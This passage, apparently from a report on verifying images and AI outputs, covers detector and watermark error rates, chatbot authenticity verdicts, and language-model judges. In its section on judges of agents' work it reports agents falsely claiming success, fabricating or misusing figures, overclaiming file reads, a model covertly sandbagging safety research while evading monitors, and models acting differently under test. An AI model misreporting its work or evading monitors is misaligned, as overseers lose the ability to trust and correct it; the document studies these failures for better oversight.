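The Intercept's main claim, that the picture was doctored, was supported by other evidence and held up. The narrower claim, that Google's AI had doctored it, depended on Gemini's reply. Google repeatedly asked for the exact wording of the prompt, which the reporters had not kept. A newsroom that checks images through a chatbot should save the file, the prompt, the full reply and the time, and repeat the check in a new chat before publishing.

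A correct verdict can also come with a false explanation. *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026) describes a Gemini-made image of Donald Trump and the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, on a golf course with Grimace, a McDonald's mascot. Gemini correctly called the image "artificially generated or edited", but added that the original photograph, taken in March 2024, showed the two men without Grimace. Novak could find no such photograph, and Gemini's link led to a picture of the men shaking hands. A tester who recorded only "AI" or "not AI" would mark this reply correct, even though anyone who trusted it would believe that the golf outing had happened.

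### Watermarks lost in cropping

In July 2026, Meta released an image generator, Muse Image, and previewed a detector for the invisible watermark it puts in every Muse picture. Meta said the watermark would survive cropping, compression, resizing and screenshots (Yildirim, 2026, *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*). Two Reuters reporters tested this within days. The detector verified all 40 of their original Muse images, but failed to verify 55% of them after cropping to between a third and a half of their original size (Vyas and Davis, 2026, *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped*).

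Meta's tool missed 22 of the 40 cropped images, which is compatible with a true miss rate of about 38% to 71% for crops of this kind. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal. The cause was damage to the watermark, along with a promise on Meta's website that gave no limit for cropping. People crop pictures for ordinary reasons, such as fitting them into a post, so the condition is realistic.

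Because of this failure, a negative result is only weak evidence that a cropped picture did not come from Muse Image. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a picture came from Muse Image, and that the detector never finds Meta's watermark in other pictures. If the picture has been cropped this heavily and the detector finds nothing, that chance falls only to about 35%. Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Reuters that catching even 90% of cases would be a great leap from catching none. That is true as long as users do not assume that the pictures the detector misses are genuine.

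Google's public detector gives a more carefully worded negative result. When Novak submitted a picture made with Grok, which does not use SynthID, the site reported that probably none of the companies using the watermark had made it, but that another company's AI might have.

The Reuters figure also changed as other outlets repeated it. Yildirim first reports, correctly, that the detector failed on more than half of the cropped images, but then writes that it identified 55% of them, which reverses the result. Anyone collecting reported errors should check them against the original test.

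### What "made or edited with AI" means

In October 2026, Full Fact investigated Google's detector and described five politicians' images as "apparently real", although the detector had labelled them "made or edited" with AI. The detector may have reported a watermark that wasn't there, a press officer or photo agency may have added one by using an AI editing feature without the politician's knowledge, or the person who posted the picture may not be telling the truth. The posters' denials don't establish which explanation is correct. Google's decision to update the detector doesn't either, because a company can change a threshold or a label without conceding that any particular verdict was false. The original camera files and a record of each edit would be much better evidence.

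An earlier British case shows that a picture of a genuine scene can acquire signs of AI. In April 2026 John Swinney, Scotland's first minister, posted a photograph of Scottish National Party (SNP) supporters below a digital billboard. Some of the signs had garbled writing, and a few bodies seemed to merge. At least two dozen social media users questioned whether the photograph was real. Full Fact's *SNP edited image sows confusion online* (2026) compared the posted image with news agency photographs, which showed a very similar scene with legible signs and a darker billboard. The party said that it had edited the picture quickly because sunlight obscured the billboard, and that the people were "100% real". It did not specifically say whether it had used AI.

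If the party did use AI, the label "edited with AI" would be correct for that picture. It would also be correct for a photograph of the MP Lee Anderson, described in Full Fact's *Fake AI-edited image of Reform UK MP Sarah Pochin circulates online*, in which someone had changed the ethnicity of some of his supporters and rewritten their sign to call the party's voters clueless. A reader who sees only the label can't tell that the edit to the first picture left its main point intact, while the edit to the second invented a different event.

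Commercial detectors do not agree on where to draw the line. Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026), in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, report a test that NewsGuard ran on 15 authentic photographs related to the US–Iran war. The testers also used AI to make two altered versions of each. One had better lighting and a blurred background, and the other had a change of meaning, such as smoke over an intact nuclear site. The table shows how many of each the tools called AI-generated:

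| Tool | Unedited (of 15) | Cosmetic edit (of 15) | Changed meaning (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

NewsGuard reports Hive's last result inconsistently, as nine images and as 73.33%, which would be 11 of 15. ScamAI flagged more of the cosmetic edits than of the deceptive ones. Its co-founder said the company classifies a real image as manipulated if the model finds any trace of an AI filter. Sightengine's founder said its basic model looks for fully generated or heavily edited images, and other models catch lighter edits.

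ScamAI's 14 flags are therefore all correct if the question is whether AI was used to edit the picture, but all false alarms if it is whether the picture misleads anyone about the scene. NewsGuard's sample is too small to rank the tools on unedited photographs, since even a tool with no false alarms on 15 pictures could have an actual false-alarm rate of about 18%. But the difference between 4 and 14 flags on the same lightly edited pictures is too large to be due to chance.

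### Who pays for each kind of error

A verifier's mistakes often harm someone other than the person who runs it, such as a person accused because of a false alarm. A 2021 Pennsylvania case shows how serious that harm can be, although it began with the police rather than a detector. A district attorney publicly accused a mother of making deepfakes of girls in her daughter's cheerleading programme, including a video of one of them vaping. Specialists who watched the video thought it was probably genuine. Two months after the accusation, Drew Harwell reported in The Washington Post that prosecutors had acknowledged they could not prove it was fake. They went on with harassment charges over anonymous messages, but by then the deepfake story had spread around the world.

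Other false alarms lead people to reject authentic evidence. In October 2023, after Hamas's attack on Israel, the Israeli government published a photograph of a child's burned body. The free detector AI or Not labelled it AI-generated, and people who wanted to dismiss the picture shared the result. The technology site 404 Media reported that Hany Farid, a specialist in image forensics at Berkeley, found no sign that AI had made it. Dismissing such a picture harms the victim's family, the photographer and anyone trying to document the attack.

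Real photographs of war seem especially likely to be misjudged as synthetic. ZeroGPT's chief executive told NewsGuard that compression, blur, high contrast and unusual lighting can make a real image look synthetic, and that news pictures from conflict zones often have several of these features. A false alarm rate measured on holiday photographs may therefore understate the rate for the pictures people most want to dispute.

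When a verifier misses a fake, the harm often falls on the people depicted. Full Fact examined four AI-generated videos that appeared to show Muslims blocking British streets to pray, which had drawn hundreds of negative comments, apparently from people who believed them. The detector correctly found SynthID watermarks in all four, but a wrong "genuine" verdict would have given the hostility official-looking support. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) reported for AFP that when people in the Philippines asked a chatbot about a viral picture of a lawmaker caught up in a corruption scandal, it failed to recognise the picture as fake, even though it had generated the picture itself.

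The Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN) notes that a detector trained on politicians may recognise a deepfake of Ukraine's president but do worse with a journalist who has little material online. Lesser-known people may also find a false verdict harder to correct, because they don't have a president's press office or other cameras at most of their events.

A vendor that uses the cost rule to set a threshold may count only its customers' complaints, but the photographer or the person in the picture is usually not a customer. If the vendor leaves out their losses, the threshold will be wrong even if the system's measured error rates are accurate.

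### The liar's dividend

Convincing fakes also help people who are caught on genuine recordings, because they can say the recording is fake. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called this benefit the "liar's dividend". People can benefit even if nobody has made a fake of the event, as long as listeners know that such a fake is possible.

Bayes' theorem shows how a liar who denies a genuine video benefits from other people's fakes. A denial is weak evidence, because guilty people issue them too. Suppose that 90% of people shown in a fake scandal video deny it, and so do 60% of those shown in a genuine one. The denial then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If listeners believe that 1% of such videos are fake, the denial raises the probability of a fake to only about 1.5%. If they believe that 20% are fake, it raises the probability to about 27%. The denial is equally informative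 in both cases, so the liar gains because other people's fakes have raised the base rate, or at least listeners' estimate of it.

In the best-known measurement, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in the American Political Science Review. Participants saw reports of real political scandals, followed by invented responses from the politician. False claims that a story was misinformation raised support for the politician more than an apology or silence did. The effect appeared when the scandal was reported in text but largely disappeared when participants saw video. The claims did not lower trust in the media.

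These results suggest that the dividend is real but limited by the strength of the evidence. That limit may not last, because the researchers ran the experiments before convincing AI video was widely available, and people who now see such video every day may be readier to doubt a genuine clip. A survey also measures what participants say about a politician immediately afterwards, and they may vote differently months later.

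The politicians in the experiments could offer only their own word, but a detector can supply what looks like independent support. In 2026, Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu posted a video of himself in a café after false claims that an Iranian missile had killed or injured him. Blachez and colleagues report that social media users shared a result from Hive giving a 96.9% probability that AI had made the video, and treated this as proof that Netanyahu was dead. Comparison with other pictures of the same café confirmed that the video was authentic. A filter or light edit seems to have blurred the background slightly and prompted the flag. In this case Netanyahu's opponents, rather than Netanyahu himself, used the possibility of a fake to dismiss the video.

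Hive was one of the two tools that raised no false alarms on NewsGuard's unedited photographs. A detector with a good average record can still flag a genuine item, and people who want to discredit an item can keep trying detectors until one flags it. At least one of the five tools wrongly flagged between 6 and 10 of NewsGuard's 15 authentic photographs, depending on how many of the tools' errors fell on the same photographs. For someone who tried all five tools to discredit a photograph, the false alarm rate was therefore at least 40%, compared with an average of 13% for a single tool.

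By the same arithmetic, any flag is weaker evidence when an interested party offers it. A flag from the earlier example verifier, with its 5% false alarm rate, has a likelihood ratio of 19. If someone runs five such verifiers with independent errors and shows only a flag, a genuine item has about a 23% chance of being flagged at least once, and the ratio falls to about 4. Re-encoding the file and resubmitting it would give them more attempts. An editor who receives a screenshot of a detector's verdict should ask how many other checks the sender ran, then run the newsroom's chosen detector on the best available copy.

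### Why cases cannot give an error rate

One confirmed false alarm disproves a claim that a detector never makes them. Reported cases can also reveal kinds of failure nobody had thought to test for, such as Gemini's repeated verdicts or its invented golf photograph. But they can't show how often a failure happens, because nobody counts the checks that went right.

Google receives a million verification requests a day, according to BriefTea's *Real or AI?*, a short summary of a TechCrunch report from October 2026. At that volume, an error rate of one in 10,000 would produce 100 wrong answers a day, and a rate of one in 100 would produce 10,000. Either rate is compatible with the few errors that journalists have described, because most users have no way to discover a mistake or bring it to a reporter.

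Correct verdicts become news mainly when the fake is famous. In July 2026, The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* described how the watermark exposed a hoax image of the US senator Mitch McConnell. But in January, The Intercept had mentioned a fake arrest photograph of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro that SynthID had identified. Even successes involving world-famous politicians are easy to lose track of, so probably nobody has a record of the routine ones.

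Published errors are also a skewed sample. The owner of a genuine photograph usually knows it is genuine and has a reason to complain about a false alarm, as the five British politicians did. After a miss, the only person who knows the truth may be the one who made the fake. News reports therefore tend to include too many false alarms relative to misses, and too many cases involving public figures. Counting the reports for each detector would also be misleading, because a popular tool will attract more of them than an obscure one with the same error rate.

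The Reuters and NewsGuard articles are more useful for estimating error rates because the reporters chose a set of images and published the results for all of them. Their percentages therefore have a known denominator, even if the samples are small. Adding single incidents such as the Netanyahu video wouldn't improve the estimate, since that video drew attention because the verdict was wrong.

Testers can turn a single incident into a measurement by recreating its conditions on files with known answers. After the Reuters report, for example, a newsroom could crop several hundred watermarked images by different amounts to find where detection starts to fail. It could also repeat Schenk's four-chat test, which takes only eight uploads, after each update to Gemini to check whether the old fault has returned.

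## Language models as judges of evidence and of other AI systems' work

Gemini's repeated verdicts came from a fault between a watermark detector and the model that reported its results. Often no detector is involved, and a user who uploads a picture and asks a chatbot "is this real?" gets the model's own judgement. Companies also use language models to check the reports, test results and logs that other AI systems produce. In both cases the user needs to know the model's error rates, which the model cannot supply.

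### How a model produces a verdict and a confidence

A language model breaks the question and the file into small units called tokens. It calculates how probable each possible next token is, picks one, and repeats this until the reply is complete. It produces the words "real" and "fake" in the same way as any others. It usually picks tokens partly by chance, so it can give different verdicts on the same picture.

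Some chatbots search the web before they answer, so their verdicts depend on what the search returns. Full Fact's *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (2025) describes searches for stills from misleading videos. For at least ten clips, Google's AI summaries missed that the content was inauthentic or gave other false information. One video, apparently of people on a beach in Goa, had spread as footage of asylum seekers arriving in Dover, and the summary also placed the scene in Dover. Google attributed the errors to search results that combined a visual match with false information from web pages and social media, which means a false caption posted with a video can lead the AI to repeat the same claim.

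A user can ask the model how sure it is, but the percentage it gives is also generated text. An answer of "90% sure" describes one item and is not an error rate. It is informative only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right on about 90% of the items for which it gives that figure.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions three times each, along with the probability that each answer was right. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. Someone who guesses among four options and always claims 25% confidence scores 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer at 0.105. The questions covered subjects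 such as arithmetic and spatial reasoning, not authenticity.

Good calibration on one task may not carry over to another. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, fitted corrections to judges' stated confidence on one kind of task and applied them to others. A common correction did harm in 34% of these transfers, while a simpler one, fitted to just 16 labelled items from the new task, did harm in 9%. Most of the judges were small open models, so the percentages may not hold for the largest ones. But any judge needs labelled items from the new task, because the same stated confidence can go with different accuracy on different material. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an extreme case in which every language-model judge was confident but close to guessing on prose that had no reference answer, and disputed photographs usually lack one too.

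### Chatbots and viral pictures

In February 2026, Full Fact began asking several chatbots about the claims it was checking, shortly before it published its articles. It identified 39 major errors in the first five months. But it does not report how many questions it asked, so the error rate can't be calculated.

Full Fact's list has 39 entries but more than 39 wrong answers, because one entry can cover up to four models. The 33 entries from before publication describe about 60 wrong answers. Those 60 would be 24% of all answers if the reporters had put 50 claims to five models, and 2.4% if they had put 500 claims to them.

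The errors about authenticity were nearly all misses, in which a model judged AI-generated pictures to be real, for example, or old footage to show a recent event. Gemini 3.1 Pro raised the only false alarm on the list when it labelled real footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates as AI-generated. It made the same error again after Full Fact had published its article. Fact-checkers mostly examine claims that turn out to be false, so the trial probably gave the models few chances to reject something genuine, and the imbalance doesn't show that they rarely raise false alarms.

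OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used a developer channel instead of the ordinary ChatGPT service, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the image or video files. Google also objected to the channel and said the Gemini models were out of date. When Google retested the claims on the Gemini website, the answers "consistently debunked" them. By then, Full Fact had put its articles online and had already seen models give corrected answers that cited those articles. The retest therefore can't show how the website would have answered while the claims were new.

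NewsGuard's test has a clear denominator. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, made 20 videos of false news stories with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Sora adds a visible moving logo, which they removed from one copy of each video with a free tool. They gave both copies to three chatbots and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which makes 40 answers per chatbot for each version:

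| Chatbot | Failed to identify the video as AI-made, logo removed | Failed, logo visible |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 38 of 40 | 12 of 40 |
| ChatGPT | 37 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Gemini | 31 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

These failures include refusals to answer, so the true miss rates may be somewhat lower, and the 40 answers concern only 20 videos. Still, the large difference between the two columns suggests that the chatbots relied mainly on the logo. Grok sometimes failed even when the logo was present, and attributed one video to "Sora News", an outlet that does not exist.

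The test contained no genuine videos, so it can't provide a false alarm rate. NewsGuard also doesn't state which versions of the chatbots it used.

### Forged identity cards and screenshots

Two tests from 2026 report both kinds of error. For *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026), researchers printed 140 forged identity cards on plastic, photographed each with four devices, and added 136 images of genuine cards. Zhang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *TextFake*, collected 10,000 real screenshots and pictures of paper documents in 28 languages. They generated 10,000 fakes with a similar mix of topics, removed the metadata from every file and re-encoded all of them in the same way. These are the results for some of the general-purpose models:

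| Model | Material | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Identity cards | 5.9% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Identity cards | 2.9% | 30.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Screenshots and documents | 2.6% | 62.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Screenshots and documents | 1.2% | 49.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Screenshots and documents | 6.6% | 44.9% |

The last row is less certain than the others because Zhang and colleagues report an overall accuracy of 77.9% for Gemini, but its two error rates imply about 74%.

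All five models missed fakes far more often than they raised false alarms, so a "fake" verdict is stronger evidence than a "genuine" one. A "fake" verdict multiplies the odds that a screenshot is fake by between about 8 and 42 (its likelihood ratio). A "genuine" verdict from Claude Sonnet 4.6 only halves those odds, and one from GPT-5.4 lowers them by about a third. An insurer who checks claimants' documents this way would therefore learn much more when a model flags a document than when it passes one. Other models can err toward false alarms, as GLM-5.2 did when it flagged every genuine image in *VendorBench-100*.

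The text in a screenshot seems to make a fake harder to detect. When Zhang and colleagues compared fakes from a single image generator, GPT-5.4's detection rate was 55.5 percentage points higher for natural scenes than for text-heavy images.

In the identity-card test, the researchers also used each model's stated confidence as a threshold, which they raised until the model accepted only 1% of the forged-card images. GPT-5 then rejected 78% of genuine cards, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected all of them. Gemini must have rated more than 1% of the forgeries at least as likely to be genuine as any real card, so no threshold could hold accepted forgeries to 1% and still accept any real cards. The forgeries came from only 140 cards and there were only 136 genuine images, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but sample size does not explain a result this poor.

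### Models that check other AI systems' work

An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps. It may run an experiment, change a customer's booking or test a program, and then report what it did. People can't read every log, so developers often have another model check whether the report is true. This is also a question of authenticity, because the agent is claiming that the work in its report took place.

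Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service tasks, such as changing a flight. A database recorded what each agent had done. The agents failed 1,730 tasks, and in 616 of these they told the customer that they had succeeded. Advani then gave about 300 of the records to five judge models with five sets of instructions. The best combination separated false claims of success from true ones with an AUC of 0.64, and showing judges the full task specification did not improve the result.

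The judges seem to have relied on confident language. They rated agents that admitted failure as more likely to have failed than agents that falsely claimed success. A simple program trained on word patterns in these records reached an AUC of about 0.83 on new tasks. By flagging a tenth of the records, it found 72% of the false claims, compared with 13% for the best judge. Advani had used wording to identify the false claims, which could favour a program trained on word patterns. But the program did about as well without the agents' final messages, and a similar one did even better on a second set of tasks where both the claim and the outcome came from database records. The judges, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old models.

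A newer model did better on a narrower question. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments. Two of the researchers checked 211 numbers in the papers against the agents' files and found that 158 were supported and 53 were not. They then gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same instructions, the surrounding text and the three file entries most likely to contain each number. It wrongly rejected about 5% of the supported numbers (false alarms) and wrongly accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, or 36% (misses).

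All 19 misses were genuine numbers used incorrectly, such as one run's result presented as an average of several. The judge caught all six numbers that had no source in the files. An agent's report can therefore make a false claim using only genuine figures, and a judge that only checks whether the figures appear in the files will accept it. The researchers also used Claude to check whether their labels followed their own rules, so the labels were not wholly independent of the judge. They revised four labels after a consistency review, each to the answer the second researcher had already chosen, so any effect is probably small.

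Judges can each be consistent and still disagree with one another. The official AI judge of the benchmark that supplied the papers gave the same verdict on at least 93% of criteria when it regraded a paper. Claude Opus 5.5, run as a second judge of whole papers, was at least as consistent, but it passed 12 of 30 papers on integrity while the official judge passed six. Nobody established the correct verdicts, so the higher pass rate may reflect leniency or better judgement.

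Human labels can reveal which way a judge errs. In *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of financial language models, DeepSeek agreed with a human marker on 91.4% of answers and Claude Sonnet 5 on 90.0%. DeepSeek tended to reject answers the human accepted, while Claude tended to accept answers the human rejected. Switching from DeepSeek to Claude raised the financial models' scores by 4 to 15 points, although the judges' agreement rates were almost the same.

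Monitoring inside AI companies faces similar difficulties. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors had mostly failed to detect when one of its models covertly did poor work on safety research.

One remedy is to give the judge a record that the agent did not write. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) used software to log which files' contents reached an agent. The judge received this list with the agent's report, so it only had to decide whether the report claimed a full reading of files that the agent had never opened. The judge can still make errors, but it does not have to infer from confident prose what the log already records.

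### What moves a verdict when the evidence stays the same

The wording of the instructions can change a judge's accuracy, and not always in the expected direction. In Advani's second set of tasks, agents had to change something in an app, such as placing an order. One version of the judge's instructions included a hint that an agent that only reads data cannot have completed such a task. The hint raised GPT-4o's AUC from 0.39 to 0.54, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.27 with it, below the 0.37 it reached with neither the hint nor the task description. An error rate measured with one prompt may therefore not hold for another.

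Even with a fixed prompt, some verdicts are unstable. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) had GPT-4o-mini repeatedly choose the better of two answers. The model's flip rate was 46% on one coding question and zero on two general-knowledge questions. Repeating a check a few times can identify such borderline items.

The best-known bias of early language-model judges was that they often favoured whichever answer came first. According to *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026), this bias has almost disappeared from the judges of 2026. It remains in some settings, however. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) found that eight of the models it used to decide legal disputes significantly favoured whichever side was presented in a particular position. Swapping the order of the two sides is a simple way to check for this.

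A claimed source can also influence a model's verdict, as a colleague's conclusion can influence a forensic examiner. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that model judges preferred answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an ordinary person, and ranked answers attributed to an AI lower still. The judges seldom mentioned the label in their written explanations, so reading these would not have exposed its effect. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 14 models comparing literary writing chose the AI-written text 25.8 percentage points more often when it was falsely labelled as human than when it was labelled correctly.

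The effect is smaller in some other decisions. *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) tested 11 models in fields such as hiring and found that cues of authority reversed 5.8% of decisions, while demographic details reversed 2.2%. These experiments measured preferences and decisions, not verdicts on authenticity, but a plausible inference from them is that a model would accept a forged document more readily if the file name or caption attributed it to a ministry. Testers could measure this by giving a model identical files with different attributions.

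### When the judge and the author make the same mistakes

A judge model might favour work by a model from the same company because it sees the name or because it shares that model's mistakes. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) separates these two causes. Scores changed when researchers labelled identical research proposals as the judge's own work or as another model's, but the true author made no significant difference. Hiding names might remove the bias caused by labels, although this still needs testing.

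Hiding which model wrote an answer cannot remove the mistakes that model shares with the judge. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%. The researchers then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers wrong on questions where it had erred.

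The comparison of Claude with the official judge may show the same problem. Claude marked fewer criteria as failed than the official judge did for every company's agents. The gap was largest, at 8.6 percentage points, for agents from Anthropic, which makes Claude, compared with 2.2 points for OpenAI's agents. With only 30 papers, chance could explain the difference.

Choosing a judge from another company may help less than one would expect. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* gives a formula for the share of false claims that two models both accept. If they accept shares p₁ and p₂ separately, and their errors have correlation r, the shared rate is

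p₁p₂ + r × √[p₁(1 − p₁)] × √[p₂(1 − p₂)]

If two models each accept 30% of false claims and the correlation between their errors (r) is 0.25, both will accept the same false claim about 14% of the time. Halving the correlation lowers this to about 12%, while cutting each model's error rate to 20% lowers it to 8%. In this example, improving the models' accuracy helps more than making their errors less correlated.

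The study's measurements support this. On average, the two models in a pair both accepted about 13% of false claims. When the researchers read the models' internal activity instead of their written answers, errors were less correlated between models from different families than between models from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted was almost the same, 8.9% for mixed pairs against 9.8%, and with another way of reading the activity it was slightly higher for mixed pairs. Different kinds of judge can also share errors. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, another type of judge made 84 confident errors, and the middle verdict of three language models repeated 73 of them.

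Testers can find some of the errors that two models share even without knowing whether a photograph is authentic. If both models answer yes to "Is this photograph unaltered?" and also to "Has someone altered this photograph?", each must have answered one question wrongly. The check misses consistent mistakes, such as answering yes to the first question and no to the second when the photograph has been altered.

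### Correcting a judge's reported rate

Suppose a company has a model check 10,000 agents' reports for fabricated results, and it flags 6% of them. The true rate of fabrication is probably not 6%, because some flags are false alarms and some fabrications go unflagged. If t is the true rate, the flagged rate has two parts:

flagged rate = t × detection rate + (1 − t) × false alarm rate

Solving for t gives

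true rate = (flagged rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model judges. If a judge flags 600 of 10,000 reports (6%), and it detects 80% of fabricated reports and wrongly flags 4% of honest ones, the estimated fabrication rate is (6% − 4%) / (80% − 4%), or about 2.6%. That is about 263 fabricated reports, of which the judge flags about 210 and misses about 53. The other 390 or so flagged reports are honest, so only about 35% of the flags are right. The correction estimates how many reports are fabricated but doesn't identify which ones.

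The true rate can also be higher than the flagged rate. Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured detection and false alarm rates of about 64% and 5% for Claude Opus 5.5. At those rates, a flagged rate of 8% implies a true rate of about 5%, but a flagged rate of 30% implies a true rate of about 42%, because at that level misses outnumber false alarms.

The two error rates are themselves estimates from a limited number of items that people have labelled. For the company that saw 6% of its reports flagged, small changes in those estimates matter a great deal:

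| False alarm rate | True rate at 70% detection | At 80% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 4.5% | 3.9% | 3.4% |
| 4% | 3.0% | 2.6% | 2.3% |
| 5% | 1.5% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

A change of one percentage point in the false alarm rate has more effect here than a change of ten points in the detection rate. The standard approximation for combining independent uncertainties shows why:

variance of true rate ≈ [V(flagged) + (1 − t)² × V(false alarm) + t² × V(detection)] / (detection rate − false alarm rate)²

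Each V is the variance of one estimated rate. When t is small, multiplying by t² removes almost all the uncertainty about the detection rate, but multiplying by (1 − t)² leaves nearly all the uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. Suppose the 4% false-alarm rate was measured on 200 honest reports and the 80% detection rate on 100 fabricated ones. The margin of error for the true rate of fabrication is about 3.5 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from no fabrication to about 6%. With 4,000 honest reports, the margin shrinks to about one point. A company that expects few fabrications should therefore put most of its labelling effort into honest reports.

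*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this to a different question, whether pairs of peer-review comments make the same point. GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 matching pairs and correctly rejected 91 of 94 others. To get a range for the corrected rate, the researchers repeated the calculation 10,000 times, each time resampling the papers and drawing new values for both error rates. Treating the measured error rates as exact would have made the range too narrow.

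*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that the correction becomes unstable when a judge can hardly tell the two kinds of item apart. If a judge flags 20% of fabrications and 15% of honest reports, the formula divides by the difference, 0.05, so an error of one percentage point in the flagged rate shifts the result by 20 points. The result is negative when the flagged rate is below the false alarm rate. That may happen by chance when fabrication is rare, but it can also mean that the judge behaves differently on the new reports.

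The formula assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for the new reports as for the labelled ones, but a judge tested on short reports may miss more fabrications in long ones. The human labels may also be wrong, in which case the measured rates describe agreement with the labellers, not accuracy. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows how to adjust for this if the labellers' own error rates are known and their mistakes are independent of the judge's. The mistakes would not be independent if, for example, the labellers and the judge both trusted confident prose.

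A judge's finding of no faults can be particularly misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge in a commercial system that recognised about a fifth of the fault patterns that people had found. The study concludes that, without independent human data, a judge's reported fault rate of 0% cannot put an upper limit on the true rate. That would be too pessimistic if the judge had a 20% chance of catching each fault, because no flags in 3,000 independent reports would then put the true rate below about 0.5%. But if the judge always misses certain kinds of fault, having it check more reports won't reveal them, so people have to check some unflagged reports themselves.

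### How far the comparison with forensic examiners holds

Language-model judges need black-box tests, just as fingerprint examiners do, but these tests are far easier to run on models. Zhang and colleagues tested each model on 20,000 images, while the FBI's fingerprint examiners judged about 100 pairs each. With a model, testers can also repeat every item and change one detail at a time.

However, 20,000 verdicts from one model are like 20,000 verdicts from one examiner. An independent colleague would probably have caught each false identification in the FBI's test. But a second copy of a model has the same weaknesses as the first, so it is likely to repeat any error that doesn't come from chance. A flaw in the model can also affect every newsroom that uses it, not just one examiner's cases in one laboratory, though a developer who finds the flaw can correct it everywhere at once.

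A company can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, whereas an examiner's skills usually change slowly. Full Fact could not tell which versions people were using in apps and online, and it accessed ChatGPT and Grok without specifying a model. Google could then dismiss the Gemini results as out of date. A newer version isn't always better. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst Brier score in ConfidenceBench, behind Google's older 2.5 models. A published error rate should therefore come with the model's exact version, the prompt, the settings and the date. The tester should keep a fixed set of labelled items and retest the model on them after every change.

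That set has to stay private, because a model that can search the web may find the answers there, as the chatbots did when they corrected themselves by citing Full Fact's articles. Those corrections helped users, but they are little evidence of how the chatbots would handle a new fake.

Some language models can also recognise that they are being tested, even on items they have never seen, for instance from an artificial scenario or a familiar style of prompt. A model might then judge differently, as a human examiner might, but the studies of judges described here did not measure this. Testers could give a judge the same items in an obvious test and in its normal work, and compare the error rates.

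For judges of agents' reports, testers can make such items by taking an honest report from real work, replacing one result with a number from a different experiment in the same files, and returning the report to the normal queue. They then know the right answer without anyone labeling it, and the altered report tests for the kind of error that Claude Opus 5.5 missed most often. A random number would be easier to catch because it would probably match nothing in the agent's records.

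## What courts and standards bodies require

A party to a lawsuit has to persuade a judge to trust a verifier, whereas a newsroom can decide for itself how much proof it wants. US federal courts treat the authenticity of an item and the reliability of an expert method as separate questions, with different standards of proof. The existing rules do not clearly cover a verifier's result presented without an expert.

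### Authenticity and reliability

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a shopkeeper who offers a video of a robbery as evidence must authenticate it. This means offering enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the video is what the shopkeeper says it is. Testimony from someone who recognises the people and the place is usually enough. The judge does not have to be convinced that the video is genuine, and the other side can still argue to the jury that it is fake.

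Many state courts apply a similar rule. *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed* (Brown, 2026) describes State v. Amyda, in which the Iowa Supreme Court upheld a conviction based partly on a video of a man sexually abusing a sleeping woman. Police never found the device that made the recording and could not trace the file's history. But the woman recognised her bedroom, her clothing and a tattoo on the defendant's hand, and the court held that this was enough. The defence pointed to well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that someone had altered this video.

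Expert opinion has to meet a higher standard. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals (1993), the Supreme Court told trial judges to screen scientific testimony and suggested five things to consider:

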